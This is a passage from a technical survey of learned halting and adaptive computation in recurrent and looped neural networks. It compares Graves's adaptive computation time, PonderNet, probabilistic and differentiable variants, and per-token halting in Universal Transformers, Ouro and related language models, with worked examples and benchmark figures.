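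Fojo and colleagues' adaptive networks also did worse on addition than Graves's, which succeeded at every penalty. Differences in training may be part of the reason. Fojo and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high and a single process, whereas Graves ran 16 in parallel for a million iterations each, or about 16 million updates. None of the successful runs in the table took more than a million updates, so the failed ones may have stopped too early. If so, longer training could have narrowed the gap between the two methods, but it would not change the finding that a fixed number of steps can solve both tasks.

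Fojo and colleagues argue on their project page that fixed repetition is a fairer baseline than a plain recurrent network. This seems right, although someone has to find a number of steps that works. Two steps solved parity but not addition, and training became unstable with too many repetitions. Graves's method found a workable number automatically on both tasks, but only at some penalties, so its users have to search for a penalty instead, which is harder to interpret than a number of steps.

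### Does choosing the number per input ever help?

Later comparisons on tasks other than parity and addition gave more mixed results. In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) applied one Transformer layer repeatedly to every word of a text and used Graves's rule to decide when to stop at each position. On LAMBADA, where the model has to predict a missing word from several preceding sentences, the adaptive model had a validation perplexity of 134, compared with 279 for a model fixed at six steps. The adaptive model averaged 8.2 steps, so the extra steps alone could explain that gap. But models fixed at eight and nine steps did not beat it either, which is early evidence for choosing the number of steps per input. On machine translation, the same halting rule made results slightly worse.

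*Beyond Memorization* (2025) used a puzzle in which a row of 20 cells, each 0 or 1, changes according to a hidden rule. A small network had to work out the rule from ten successive rows and predict a row up to four changes ahead. The adaptive networks had averaged at most three steps, so the fixed versions always took three. When the networks predicted only the final row, fixed steps gave better results than adaptive ones for an ordinary Transformer predicting two or three changes ahead, but worse results for a Transformer with added memory predicting two ahead. When the networks also predicted all the rows in between, fixed steps did worse for both types.

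Too many steps can also reduce accuracy, which is another reason to let a network choose how many to take. In *RecurTrace* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter language model answered 54.7% of a set of mathematics questions correctly with two passes through its repeated layers, 53.6% with eight and 47.5% with sixteen. A halting head, which decides when to stop, beat the best fixed setting by 2.2 percentage points with a minimum of two passes and about the same amount of computation.

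These comparisons still mix adaptivity with other differences. For instance, an adaptive network trained by Graves's method averages its steps, whereas Repeat-RNN uses only the last one. Butkus, Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, avoided this problem by averaging in both versions of their image network. The network made a prediction at each of five steps and combined the predictions using learned weights, which were the same for every image in one version and depended on the image in the other. When both versions relied on equally late steps on average, the one with image-dependent weights was more accurate. But the network ran all five steps in both versions, so the result supports weighting the steps differently for each image and does not show that the network could have stopped early.

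Wu and colleagues tested more directly whether it matters which tokens get more steps. They took a trained model with a halting head, recorded how many steps each token used, and then randomly shuffled those counts among the tokens. The weights and the average computation stayed the same, so any loss had to come from giving the steps to the wrong tokens. Shuffling made prediction worse by 0.008 bits per byte, about two-fifths of the model's lead over a model without a halting head that ran for the same average number of steps.

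The head in that test learned from a loss that scores every step separately. With Graves's method, Wu and colleagues found no clear benefit from varying the number of steps. At a penalty of 0.0001, when nearly every token ran all eight steps, the model beat the one without a halting head by 0.013 bits per byte. At 0.01, when the number of steps varied around an average of 7.35, the lead was about 0.012. Since the lead appeared with almost no variation, it must come from another difference in training. When they relaxed the threshold so that tokens stopped earlier, the lead was gone by an average of about 6.5 steps.

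In Ouro, a released looped model that makes up to four passes per token, it mattered far more which tokens got the extra passes. Wu and colleagues set its halting threshold so that tokens averaged 2.44 passes. Keeping that average but assigning two or three passes regardless of the token made prediction worse by 0.30 bits per byte.

The two models probably differ because stopping early worsens one model's predictions much more than the other's. Running every token for three passes instead of two improves Ouro by 0.43 bits per byte, and some tokens gain much more from the extra pass than others. In the models that Wu and colleagues trained, going from three steps to eight improves prediction by only about 0.02, so choosing which tokens get the extra steps can help little. Parity is the extreme case, since two steps solve every vector and a network that chooses well can save only a fraction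 of a step.

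## What can replace the hand-set price on computation?

Users of Graves's method have to find a time penalty by trial and error, because prediction errors and computing steps have no common unit. Later methods train the stopping decision differently, mostly by treating the halting scores as probabilities. They fixed several weaknesses of Graves's loss, but nearly all of them still use a hand-set number that determines the penalty for each step.

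### A prior on the number of steps

*Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017), by Figurnov and colleagues, treats the number of steps as a latent variable, a quantity that isn't in the data and that the model has to infer. The halting score at each step is the probability of stopping there if the network has not already stopped. The designer also chooses a prior, a distribution over step counts that applies before the network receives any input. In this prior, each step count is e^(−τ) times as probable as the count one lower.

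Training maximizes the log-probability of the correct answer plus the logarithm of the prior, averaged over the halting distribution. The logarithm turns the prior's constant factor into a penalty of τ per step, so the loss contains τ times the expected number of steps. The designer still has to choose τ, but it now describes how quickly the prior probability falls with each extra step. With τ = 0.01, the prior makes a run of four steps about 1% less probable than a run of three.

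This is close to the penalty that Graves's networks avoided by giving a late step a small weight and a large output. Figurnov and colleagues prevent this workaround by sampling the stopping step during training, so the network usually has to produce its answer from something close to a single step's result.

Training with random yes/no draws normally requires REINFORCE, which gives noisy gradients. Figurnov and colleagues replaced each draw with a smooth approximation. For example, a halting score of 0.7 comes from a sigmoid input of 0.85. If the random noise for this draw is 0.41, the input rises to 1.25. Dividing by a "temperature" of 2/3 gives 1.88, and the sigmoid of that is 0.87. Most draws land near 0 or 1, so they behave much like real yes/no decisions, but the gradient can pass through them because every operation is smooth.

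They tested this on image networks that made up to 1,344 separate stopping decisions per image. At that number, the gradients from REINFORCE had about a hundred times the variance of those from the smooth version, and REINFORCE was about as accurate only with 84 decisions or fewer. The smooth version balanced accuracy and computation as well as Graves's rule did. It also worked almost equally well when the network stopped at the first score above 0.5, a shortcut that lowered the accuracy of networks trained with Graves's rule by at least 5%. Figurnov and colleagues describe a version for recurrent networks but tested only image networks in which each layer has its own weights.

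### Letting each step limit the later ones

Eyzaguirre and Soto (2020), in *Differentiable Adaptive Computation Time for Visual Reasoning*, got rid of the jumps in Graves's loss by never stopping during training. In their method, a high score means that the network is uncertain and later steps should still count. The product of the scores so far, pₙ = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₙ, limits how much the next step can change the answer:

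aₙ = pₙ₋₁ · yₙ + (1 − pₙ₋₁) · aₙ₋₁

Here yₙ is the answer from step n alone, aₙ is the running answer, and p₀ = 1. If the first three scores are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the products are 0.9, 0.45 and 0.045. The second step then supplies 90% of the running answer at that point, the third supplies 45%, and a fourth could supply only 4.5%. The ponder cost is the sum of these products. It varies smoothly with every score, but the method still multiplies it by a hand-chosen time penalty.

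At test time, the network stops when the remaining steps can no longer change which answer is most probable. Suppose the leading answer has a probability of 0.8 after three steps, the runner-up has 0.1, and two steps remain, each with a weight of at most 0.045 in the final answer. In the worst case, both steps would give the leader 0 and the runner-up 1. The leader's probability would then be at least 0.8 × 0.955² = 0.73 and the runner-up's at most 0.1 + 2 × 0.045 = 0.19, so the network can stop. The condition is harder to meet when more steps remain.

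Eyzaguirre and Soto added this rule to MAC, a recurrent network that answers questions about images and usually takes 12 steps. On CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-drawn objects, the adaptive version with a cap of 15 steps scored 98.72%, better than any fixed version they trained. A fixed 15 steps did worse than a fixed 12. On GQA, which uses photographs, fixed networks scored about 77.5% with two, three or four steps. Since extra steps barely helped, it is unsurprising that the adaptive networks did no better, scoring between 77.2% and 77.4%.

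On both datasets, the average number of steps rose as the penalty fell. On GQA, it went from 1.63 at a penalty of 0.05 to 3.69 at 0.001. Graves's method barely responded to its penalty, and on CLEVR it averaged only 3.2 steps and 95.8% accuracy even with no penalty. This comparison may be somewhat unfair to Graves's method, because Eyzaguirre and Soto generally left the halting bias at zero. That setting makes a network start with about two steps per input, and Sapunov's networks often failed to learn from such a start.

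### PonderNet: average the losses, not the answers

PonderNet, by Banino and colleagues, also treats each score as the probability of stopping now, given that the network has not stopped before. The overall probability of stopping at step n is therefore

pₙ = λₙ × (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₙ₋₁)

where λ is the halting score. The same three scores lead to different weights in the two methods:

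| Step | Halting score | Weight in Graves's method | Probability in PonderNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 (the remainder) | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.441 |
| Later | | 0 | 0.189 |

In this example, Graves's network always stops after the third step, while PonderNet still has a 0.189 probability of continuing. If three steps is the cap, the designer can either add the remaining 0.189 to the last step's probability, raising it to 0.63, or rescale all three probabilities to sum to 1. In training, Banino and colleagues kept running steps until the total probability of having stopped exceeded 0.95, which would require at least one more step here.

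PonderNet computes a separate prediction loss for each step and averages those losses using the halting distribution, whereas Graves's method averages the outputs and computes a single loss. In the cheat, the first output is 0 with a weight of 0.9 and the tenth is 20 with a weight of 0.1. If the correct answer is "yes", the averaged output of 2 gives a loss of only 0.13. The average of the separate losses is 0.62, because the first output has nine-tenths of the weight and is no better than a coin toss. A step with a large weight must therefore give a good answer by itself, which is necessary if the network is going to stop there.

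Averaging the losses also provides a better training signal for the halting scores. The gradient for a step's score is the probability of reaching that step multiplied by the difference between the step's loss and the average loss if the network continues. For the earlier outputs of −1, 0.5 and 2, with "yes" as the correct answer and a cap of three steps, the losses are 1.31, 0.47 and 0.13. If the network continues past the first step, it stops at the second with probability 0.3 and at the third with probability 0.7, so the average loss is 0.3 × 0.47 + 0.7 × 0.13 = 0.23. The gradient for the first score is therefore 1.08, and training lowers that score. Graves's gradient compares each step only with the last one before the network stopped. PonderNet's comparison also includes later steps that the network would seldom reach in use, so it misses less of the effect of further computation on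 the loss.

A drawback of PonderNet is that it is hard to apply several times in a row, because each possible stopping step leads to a different state and the exact loss needs every combination. Three inputs with up to ten steps each would produce 1,000 combinations, whereas Graves's method passes on one averaged state and needs at most 30 steps. Banino and colleagues suggest making one stopping decision for the whole input instead of one per item, arguing that attention-based networks such as Transformers can process inputs of varying size.

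### The price inside the prior

PonderNet's full training loss is

Σ pₙLₙ + β · KL(p ‖ p_G)

The second term compares the halting distribution with a geometric prior, in which the chance of stopping is the same at every step reached. If that chance is 0.2, the prior probabilities of stopping at steps 1, 2 and 3 are 0.2, 0.16 and 0.128, and the average is five steps if there is no cap. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pₙ log(pₙ / p_G(n)), which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. The factor β sets the weight of this term.

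The prior still imposes a penalty per step, although Banino and colleagues describe the prior as an incentive to explore different numbers of steps, not as an explicit attempt to minimize them. Apart from a constant, the divergence from a geometric prior with stopping probability λ_p equals the expected number of steps multiplied by −ln(1 − λ_p), minus the entropy of the halting distribution (a measure of how spread out it is). With λ_p = 0.2 and a weight of β = 0.01 on the divergence, the penalty is about 0.0022 per expected step.

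PonderNet's penalty differs from that of Figurnov and colleagues mainly because it includes the entropy, which they left out because they wanted one definite stopping step for each input. The entropy makes the network less likely to settle on a single step too early. PonderNet also penalizes a network that always stops at step one, whereas Graves's ponder cost is lowest for such a network.

### What PonderNet achieved

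On the 64-position parity task, Banino and colleagues tried ten values of λ_p, and the network failed to learn only at 0.9, a prior of about one step. A network whose prior averaged ten steps settled at about three, so training could move the network away from its prior. A designer can also interpret λ_p directly, unlike Graves's time penalty, because 1/λ_p is the expected number of steps under the prior.

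PonderNet also handled vectors with more filled positions than any in training, where Graves's method did no better than guessing. PonderNet averaged about five steps on these vectors instead of three. This doesn't show that choosing the number of steps was necessary, because the test didn't include a network fixed at three or five steps.

Banino and colleagues also tested PonderNet on bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of questions about short stories. Its average error was 0.15%, compared with 0.29% for the Universal Transformer, which uses Graves's rule. Both solved all 20 tasks, and the difference in error is much smaller than the variation between runs. PonderNet took 1,658 steps and the Universal Transformer took 10,161, but these counts may not be directly comparable because the Universal Transformer halts separately for each word, while PonderNet halts once for the whole input.

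A third test required the network to link two facts. After seeing image A paired with B, and B paired with C, it had to connect A with C. PonderNet got 97.86% right, the Universal Transformer 85.60%, and MEMO, a network designed for this task, 98.26%. PonderNet's version of the Transformer had an added memory, which may explain part of its lead over the Universal Transformer.

### How much the weight of the prior matters

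Banino and colleagues varied λ_p but kept β at 0.01. β mattered a great deal in the looped language models that Wu and colleagues trained with PonderNet's loss and a cap of eight steps. At β = 0.01, the expected number of steps rose during training to well above the prior's average of about three. Even when the halting rule stopped tokens as soon as their cumulative halting probability reached 5%, they ran for more than six steps.

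Wu and colleagues attribute this to the weights in the loss. A step with a small halting probability contributes little to the loss, so it gets little training and its answers stay poor. The halting head then learns to keep that step's probability small. A strong prior prevents this by forcing some probability onto the early steps. At β = 0.1, the model's predictions after a single step improved from about 0.3 bits per byte worse than those of a model without a halting head to about 0.06 better. The stronger prior did not help models that averaged their states, so it works only with separate losses.

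A penalty on computation can also outweigh the benefit of extra steps. *RecurTrace* (2026) tested halting heads on a language model whose other weights were frozen. Few questions benefited from extra passes, and heads trained with either Graves's penalty or PonderNet's prior stopped after one pass at all three strengths tried for each. According to the paper, this does not refute either method when the whole network is trained together. The paper's own head learned from examples labeled with the best number of passes, which avoids a general pressure to stop but requires running every depth and checking the answers.

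### Training the decision by reward

A halting head can be trained without any price on computation. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) sampled one stopping step per example and trained the halting head with REINFORCE, using the negative of the prediction loss at that step as the reward. An entropy term kept the head exploring. They trained on inputs shorter than 20 symbols and tested on up to 60. On three of four tasks, including binary addition, this method gave the highest accuracy and the least variation between runs of the training schedules they compared. The accuracy figure counts an answer as correct if any step produced it, so it measures what the network learned to compute, not how well it stopped. Without a price, training also doesn't favor five steps over ten if both give the right answer.

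In *Learning When to Think*, Salla and Stepputtis (2026) used reward for agents that act in an environment, such as simulated robots. Before each action, the agent can apply the same small network up to eight times to refine its internal state. Every step has its own action head and halting head, and the halting scores combine through PonderNet's product formula. The agent acts from a single step, without averaging across steps.

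Training treats the stopping step and the action as a single decision. Suppose the halting scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent stops at the second step and picks an action that has a probability of 0.5 at that step. The probability of the whole decision is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.135. If the agent's return (its total later reward) is better than predicted, training raises this probability by lowering the first halting score, raising the second and making the action more likely. A worse return has the opposite effect. The training algorithm, PPO, limits the size of each update. Once trained, the agent stops at the first score above 0.5.

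The loss still includes a penalty on computation, equal to 0.01 times the expected number of steps divided by eight, or 0.00125 per step. Salla and Stepputtis chose the 0.01 weight on one task, where values from 0 to 0.1 made almost no difference to the reward, and then used it for all the other tasks.

They also give a small example of how a constant price works. In three of four equally common situations, one step is enough. In the other, each step up to the fourth adds 0.25 to the reward. At any price between 0 and 0.25 per step, the best choice is one step in the easy situations and four in the hard one. Above 0.25, the best choice is one step in every situation. The price therefore doesn't need to vary with the input, but it must be lower than the gain from a useful step, which the designer rarely knows in advance.

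### Return against ponder cost on seven tasks

Salla and Stepputtis compared their agent with one that used Graves's method. The Graves agent blended the action probabilities of its steps and was trained with a ponder cost weighted at 0.01. They trained each agent five times per task. The table shows the average number of steps and, where the difference exceeded two standard errors, which agent earned more reward.

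| Task | Steps, trained on return | Steps, ponder cost | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickCube (a robot arm lifts a cube) | 3.47 | 3.80 | No clear difference |
| StackCube (a robot arm stacks cubes) | 3.77 | 4.80 | Trained on return |
| AntMaze (a legged robot crosses a maze) | 3.15 | 3.54 | No clear difference |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 3.07 | 3.42 | No clear difference |
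| Scene (a robot arm rearranges objects) | 5.05 | 6.23 | No clear difference |
| RareEvent (stacking with occasional slips) | 1.86 | 1.99 | No clear difference |
| FourRooms (navigation on a grid) | 2.43 | 6.82 | Ponder cost |

Training on return mostly saved steps and seldom raised the reward. The two agents' rewards were 0.4579 and 0.4521 on StackCube, and 0.5209 and 0.5200 on AntMaze. A third agent, whose halting head learned only to predict whether another step would change the action, earned nearly the same reward on AntMaze (0.5208) but took 3.65 steps. Each method was run with only one setting of its penalty on computation, so a different ponder-cost weight might have narrowed the gap in steps.

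The four untrained rules did worse on most of the tasks. One stopped when the agent was confident in its action, another when two successive steps gave the same action, a third when the predicted return stopped rising, and the fourth at random with a tuned probability. On StackCube, their rewards ranged from 0.4066 to 0.4378. On RTE, the best of them answered 81.1% correctly, compared with 83.3% for the agent trained on return and 83.0% for the one with a ponder cost.

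These rules were at a disadvantage because Salla and Stepputtis applied them to the network trained with its own halting head. An action head at a step where that network seldom stopped would have had little training. On RareEvent, two of the rules always stopped at the second step and scored 0.4198, against 0.5918 for the learned rule. The random rule did best of all on that task, where its probability was tuned so that it always stopped after one step.

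FourRooms is the clearest failure of training on return. The agent stopped after 2.43 steps on average and earned 0.9514, while a policy fixed at eight steps earned 0.9730. Cutting the price on computation to a tenth shrank the agent's deficit against a fixed policy with a similar average number of steps from 1.8 percentage points to 0.7. But the agent stayed behind at all 20 combinations of settings that Salla and Stepputtis tried, so too high a price can't be the only cause.

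## How did halting move from input sequences to repeated layers and single tokens?

Graves's networks finish all their steps on one input before they read the next. If the first input takes two steps and the second takes five, the network runs seven steps in a row, and it starts the second input from the averaged state it produced for the first.

A Transformer keeps a separate hidden state for every position in the sequence and updates all the positions together, so repeating a layer adds another round of updates across the whole sequence. If one token needs two updates and another needs five, the seven updates take only five rounds because the tokens share the first two. Nothing else is running when Graves's network stops working on an input, but when one token in a Transformer stops, the others may still be running and their updates may depend on its state.

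### Halting at each image location

Figurnov and colleagues addressed this problem in 2016 with an image network that had four blocks of 3, 4, 23 and 3 units. Each unit adds a correction to the features at every location of the image. They first applied Graves's rule to each block with one halting score for the whole image, so a simple image could skip the later units of a block.

They then gave every location its own halting score and running total. The halting head combines the features in a 3 × 3 neighborhood with an average over the whole image. If the neighborhood weights were zero, every location would get the same score and the whole image would stop at once, so the simpler rule is a special case of this one.

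Each unit also reads a 3 × 3 neighborhood, so a location that is still active may need features from a neighbor that has stopped. The network copies the stopped neighbor's last features forward, which is the same as applying a correction of zero. The block ends when every location has stopped, and its ponder cost is the average over all locations.

On a large set of photographs, this version balanced accuracy and computation better than whole-image halting or networks without halting. It also found objects better than ordinary networks. The network learned to spend more computation on object-like regions, and this pattern correlated well with where people look, although the training used no eye-movement data. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. To save time, the software has to skip the stopped locations, or group locations into tiles that stop together so that standard code can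 process the remaining tiles.

### One token stops at step 2, another at step 5

The Universal Transformer of 2018 applied Graves's rule to each token of a text. Its repeated attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's hidden state. For each token, the layer compares the query with the keys of the accessible tokens, converts the matches into weights that sum to 1, and uses the weighted average of those tokens' values to update the token's state.

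Suppose a text contains the tokens A and B, which can read each other, and the threshold is 0.99 as before.

| Step | A's score | A's total | B's score | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | stopped | | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | stopped | | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | stopped | | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Both tokens update their states in steps 1 and 2. A's total then exceeds the threshold, so the model freezes A's state and copies it forward unchanged. In steps 3 to 5, B can still attend to A, but A's key and value stay the same. B's attention weight on A can still change because B's query changes. A cannot use anything B computes after step 2.

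For each token, the model ends with a weighted average of its states. The weights are 0.6 and 0.4 for A's two states, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 for B's five. Many later models use only the state at which a token stopped, instead of averaging. Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026) do this in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers*, with a model they built to study halting. They measure its computation as the number of active tokens, summed over the steps. In the example, that is 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7, compared with 10 if both tokens ran for five steps.

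This saving applies only when the model is in use. Efficient training code needs the same sequence of operations every time, so Moosa and colleagues run every step for every token during training and discard the updates to tokens that have stopped.

### Why many later models dropped halting

Dehghani and colleagues found that the Universal Transformer took more steps on bAbI questions that required more facts. It averaged 2.3 steps per token for questions that required one fact, 3.1 for two and 3.8 for three. The standard deviations were 0.8, 1.1 and 2.2, so the ranges overlapped a great deal. Halting also helped on LAMBADA but slightly hurt translation.

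Many of the looped language models that followed kept the repeated layers but not the halting. Huginn trains with a varying number of passes and has no halting head. *LT2* uses a fixed number, partly because halting is sensitive to the penalty, as described earlier. *CHASE* (Yu, Matsuo and colleagues, 2026) lists two other reasons given in *LT2*: the halting rule is not differentiable, and unequal stopping times reduce how much text the hardware can process per second. Early in training, halting heads can also get stuck at a few steps, as in Sapunov's Sudoku networks.

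Early stopping is hard to add to a finished model. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a language model released in 2026, always makes two passes. In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) stopped it after one pass, and its text became degenerate and its scores fell to zero. A model probably needs to be trained to give answers at early passes before it can stop there.

### Ouro

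Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, brought learned halting back at a much larger scale. Their Ouro models have 1.4 or 2.6 billion parameters, were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, and make up to four passes through all their layers. The researchers originally used eight passes but reduced the number to four because training was unstable.

Ouro's halting head reads a token's hidden state after each pass. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), which rebuilds the smaller model, the head is a weighted sum of 2,048 numbers followed by a sigmoid, with the same weights at every pass. PonderNet's product formula combines the scores into stopping probabilities, and the fourth pass gets the remaining probability. A token stops when its cumulative stopping probability reaches a threshold, which the user can change without retraining.

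In the first of two training stages, the head learns together with the rest of the model. The loss is PonderNet's, but with a uniform prior that gives each of the four passes a probability of 0.25. Zhu and colleagues chose it because it doesn't favor early or late stopping. Without a prior, the later passes get more and more of the weight and the training until the model always uses all four, much as in the models that Wu and colleagues trained with a weak prior.

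In the second stage, only the head learns. For each token, training measures how much a pass lowered the prediction loss and converts the improvement into a target probability of continuing:

target = σ(50 × (improvement − 0.005))

An improvement of 0.05 gives a target of 0.90. The number 0.005 sets the improvement needed to justify another pass, since a smaller improvement gives a target below one half. Zhu and colleagues describe a target near 0 as the signal to stop, but their formula never gives a target below 0.44 because it counts any worsening as zero improvement. The head therefore learns a stopping probability of at most about 0.56 per pass, even when further passes are useless, and the stopping point depends heavily on the user's threshold.

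Zhu and colleagues tested the head on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The smaller model scored 60.4% with two passes for every token, 66.7% with three and 67.5% with four. With the fully trained head, it scored about 66% at an average of 2.5 passes, about 1.5 points lower than with four passes but using 37.5% fewer. Giving a random half of the questions two passes and the rest three would score about 63.6%. After the first stage of training alone, the head reached about 64%, so nearly all of its advantage over random assignment came from the second stage.

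### Mixture-of-Recursions and AdaPonderLM

*Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025), by Bae, Kim and colleagues, lets the designer fix the total amount of computation. Before each pass, a small router scores every token from its current hidden state, and only a set share with the highest scores continues. With three passes, for example, all tokens might take the first, two-thirds the second and one-third the third. Another version assigns each token its number of passes at the start.

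The router's score multiplies the output of the repeated layers, so the prediction loss can train the router. When the model generates text, it can't rank a token against later ones, because they don't exist yet. An additional loss therefore pushes the scores of selected tokens toward 1 and those of the others toward 0, so that a fixed threshold can replace the ranking.

When trained with the same amount of computation, a version with two passes averaged 43.1% on a set of standard tests, while an ordinary Transformer with about twice as many parameters averaged 42.3%. The fastest version generated text about twice as fast as the ordinary model. These figures combine the effects of repeated layers and routing, so they don't show how much the router contributed.

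Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AdaPonderLM*, let training determine how many tokens stop. After each pass, their model averages the vectors of the possible next words, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and adds the result to the token's input vector for the next pass. A small two-layer network reads the hidden state and produces a gate value between 0 and 1, which scales the added vector. If the value falls below 0.0001, the token stops permanently.

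The prediction loss trains the gates because they scale the update. After an initial period of training, Song and colleagues also penalize the lowest tenth of the gate values, which pushes the least useful updates toward zero. Each pass has its own gate network. When they tried one network for all passes, either nearly all the tokens stopped at once or almost none did. Ouro's head uses the same weights at every pass without this problem, perhaps because its uniform prior discourages both extremes.

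The gates saved little computation. The abstract gives a reduction of about 10%, but the main results show a reduction of 5% to 7.5%, from 4 times the computation of an ordinary model to 3.7 or 3.8 times. At 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, text prediction was equally good with and without gates. With gates, average accuracy on other tests, without worked examples in the prompt, fell from 56.5% to 55.9% for the smaller model and from 60.4% to 59.6% for the larger.

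A fixed number of passes did at least as well as gating in one comparison. A small gated model with up to five passes and about 10% of the computation removed had a loss of 2.729. A model without gates that used four passes for every token, 20% less computation than five, had a loss of 2.728.

### RecurTrace: one decision for the whole prompt

*RecurTrace* makes a single halting decision for a whole sequence. It repeats three middle layers of a frozen language model. After each pass, a halting head uses the average hidden state over the prompt to estimate whether to continue. The model then uses the chosen number of passes for every word of its answer.

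The head learns from yes/no labels. For each training example, the label at a given depth is "continue" if some deeper pass would lower the loss by more than 0.01. Ouro's second stage also learns from measured improvements, but only one pass at a time. RecurTrace's label can be "continue" even when the next pass doesn't help, as long as a later one does.

The head's lead of 2.2 percentage points over the best fixed setting on mathematics questions came from few decisions. With a minimum of two passes, 97.3% of the 2,400 questions stopped after two. About 65 went further, and of these, 56 changed from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong. The head scored 56.9%, while choosing the best depth for each question with knowledge of the answers would have given 61.0%.

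With about two passes, RecurTrace took 1.1 times as long as the original model, compared with 1.7 times for a fixed eight passes. The head saved no time over a fixed two passes, but it improved accuracy.

### Missing cache entries

When a language model generates text, it caches the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. A looped model normally needs separate cache entries for each pass, so Ouro's four passes take four times as much cache memory as one pass.

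Early stopping leaves gaps in this cache. If a token stops after its second pass, it has no keys and values for the third and fourth, which a later token needs if it runs those passes. RecurTrace avoids these gaps because every token in a sequence takes the same number of passes. Ouro's released code has no gaps because it runs every pass for every token.

Zhu and colleagues found that the smaller Ouro model could generate answers using only the cache entries from the fourth pass. On a test of school mathematics problems, it scored 78.85%, against 78.92% with the full cache. This cuts the cache to a quarter, but every token still runs all four passes. The method is also unreliable, since Mishra and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that scores fall to zero on many other tests.

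A better solution is to use each token's deepest available entry. If a token stopped after its second pass, later tokens also read its second-pass keys and values at passes three and four. Moosa and colleagues, Song and colleagues, and Mishra and colleagues all use versions of this rule. Mishra and colleagues applied it to the released Ouro models without retraining them. In the table, the prompt always gets all four passes, and the averages count only the generated tokens. The two models were evaluated on different sets of tests.

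| Stopping rule | Ouro 1.4B: average passes | Average score | Ouro 2.6B-Thinking: average passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2.00 | 35.8% | 2.00 | 48.9% |
| Fixed at 3 | 3.00 | 60.5% | 3.00 | 61.8% |
| Fixed at 4 | 4.00 | 64.2% | 4.00 | 62.1% |
| Halting head, threshold 0.3 | 2.39 | 59.5% | 2.24 | 58.4% |
| Halting head, threshold 0.5 | 3.05 | 62.9% | 2.83 | 62.3% |

The larger model matched its four-pass score with 29% fewer passes. But three passes for every token scored almost as well, so most of this saving doesn't require a halting head. The head is more useful at lower average pass counts, where it scores far higher than a fixed two passes. Some of this advantage comes from processing the prompt in full. When early stopping also applied to the prompt, the smaller model scored 58.0% at an average of 2.63 passes, still well above its score with a fixed two.

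Nearly all tokens in these models stop after the second pass or later, and most stop at the same pass as the token before them. Mishra and colleagues blame Ouro's prior, which pulls every token's halting distribution toward equal probabilities for all passes. They instead apply the prior to the average distribution over the tokens in a batch. If four tokens stop with certainty at passes 1, 2, 3 and 4, Ouro's loss penalizes each of them, but the new loss doesn't because their average is uniform.

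They tested the change on models with 160 million parameters. With one choice of prior, the share of neighboring tokens that stopped at least two passes apart rose from 0.2% to 19.2%. This share doesn't measure whether the extra passes go to the harder tokens. The more varied stopping also made the cache gaps more harmful, until Mishra and colleagues trained the model with early stopping in every other step.

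Skipped passes do more damage in state-space models such as Mamba, which keep a running summary of the text instead of separate entries for each token. A token that skips a pass never enters that pass's summary, so every later token relies on an incomplete summary. Yu and colleagues found that this severely worsened text prediction in a looped Mamba model. After further training in which tokens actually skipped passes, the model ran about half its passes and stayed within a few percent of its full-computation perplexity.

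### Unequal depths in a batch

Graphics processors are efficient when they apply the same operation to many tokens at once. Suppose a model is generating 32 texts together, and 31 of the current tokens stop after two passes while one needs four. If the whole batch has to wait for that token, it still takes four passes, and the last two benefit only one text.

Software can reduce the waiting by grouping tokens that need the same pass next. When a token stops, the model outputs a word, and the next token of that text joins the group waiting for the first pass. Meanwhile, other texts can continue through the deeper passes.

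Mishra and colleagues built a partial version of this for Ouro. In a run with 32 texts, tokens averaged 2.25 passes instead of four. Without early stopping, the run would have needed 1,020 batch passes. Their software needed 823, or 19% fewer. Perfect grouping would have needed only 574, or 44% fewer, but some finished tokens still had to wait for others in their group. The cache shrank to 64% of its full size.

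Zhu and colleagues ran into the same limitation when they tried to improve Ouro with reinforcement learning, which requires a model to generate many answers. Fast software for generating text assumes a fixed sequence of operations, so they tried generating with all four passes and then training as if the tokens had stopped early. This did not improve the model. Training ran normally when they used four passes throughout, but the model still did not improve, possibly because such small models had little left to gain after their earlier training.

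## How do the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model decide when to stop?

Making one halting decision for the whole input avoids most of the trouble with unequal stopping times. Two small puzzle-solving models from 2025 work this way. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, a network with 27 million parameters that reads a whole grid, fills in every cell, and then revises its answer up to 15 times. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified HRM into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has as few as 5 million parameters. Both papers call their stopping rule adaptive computation time, but it has little in common with Graves's method.

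### The puzzles

Wang and colleagues compiled Sudoku-Extreme from existing Sudoku collections. They measured difficulty by how often a solver program has to guess and backtrack. The average is 22 times per puzzle, compared with 0.45 for a recent set of handmade Sudokus. The models train on 1,000 puzzles and shuffled copies of them, and are tested on about 423,000 others. Scores are the percentage of puzzles with every cell correct.

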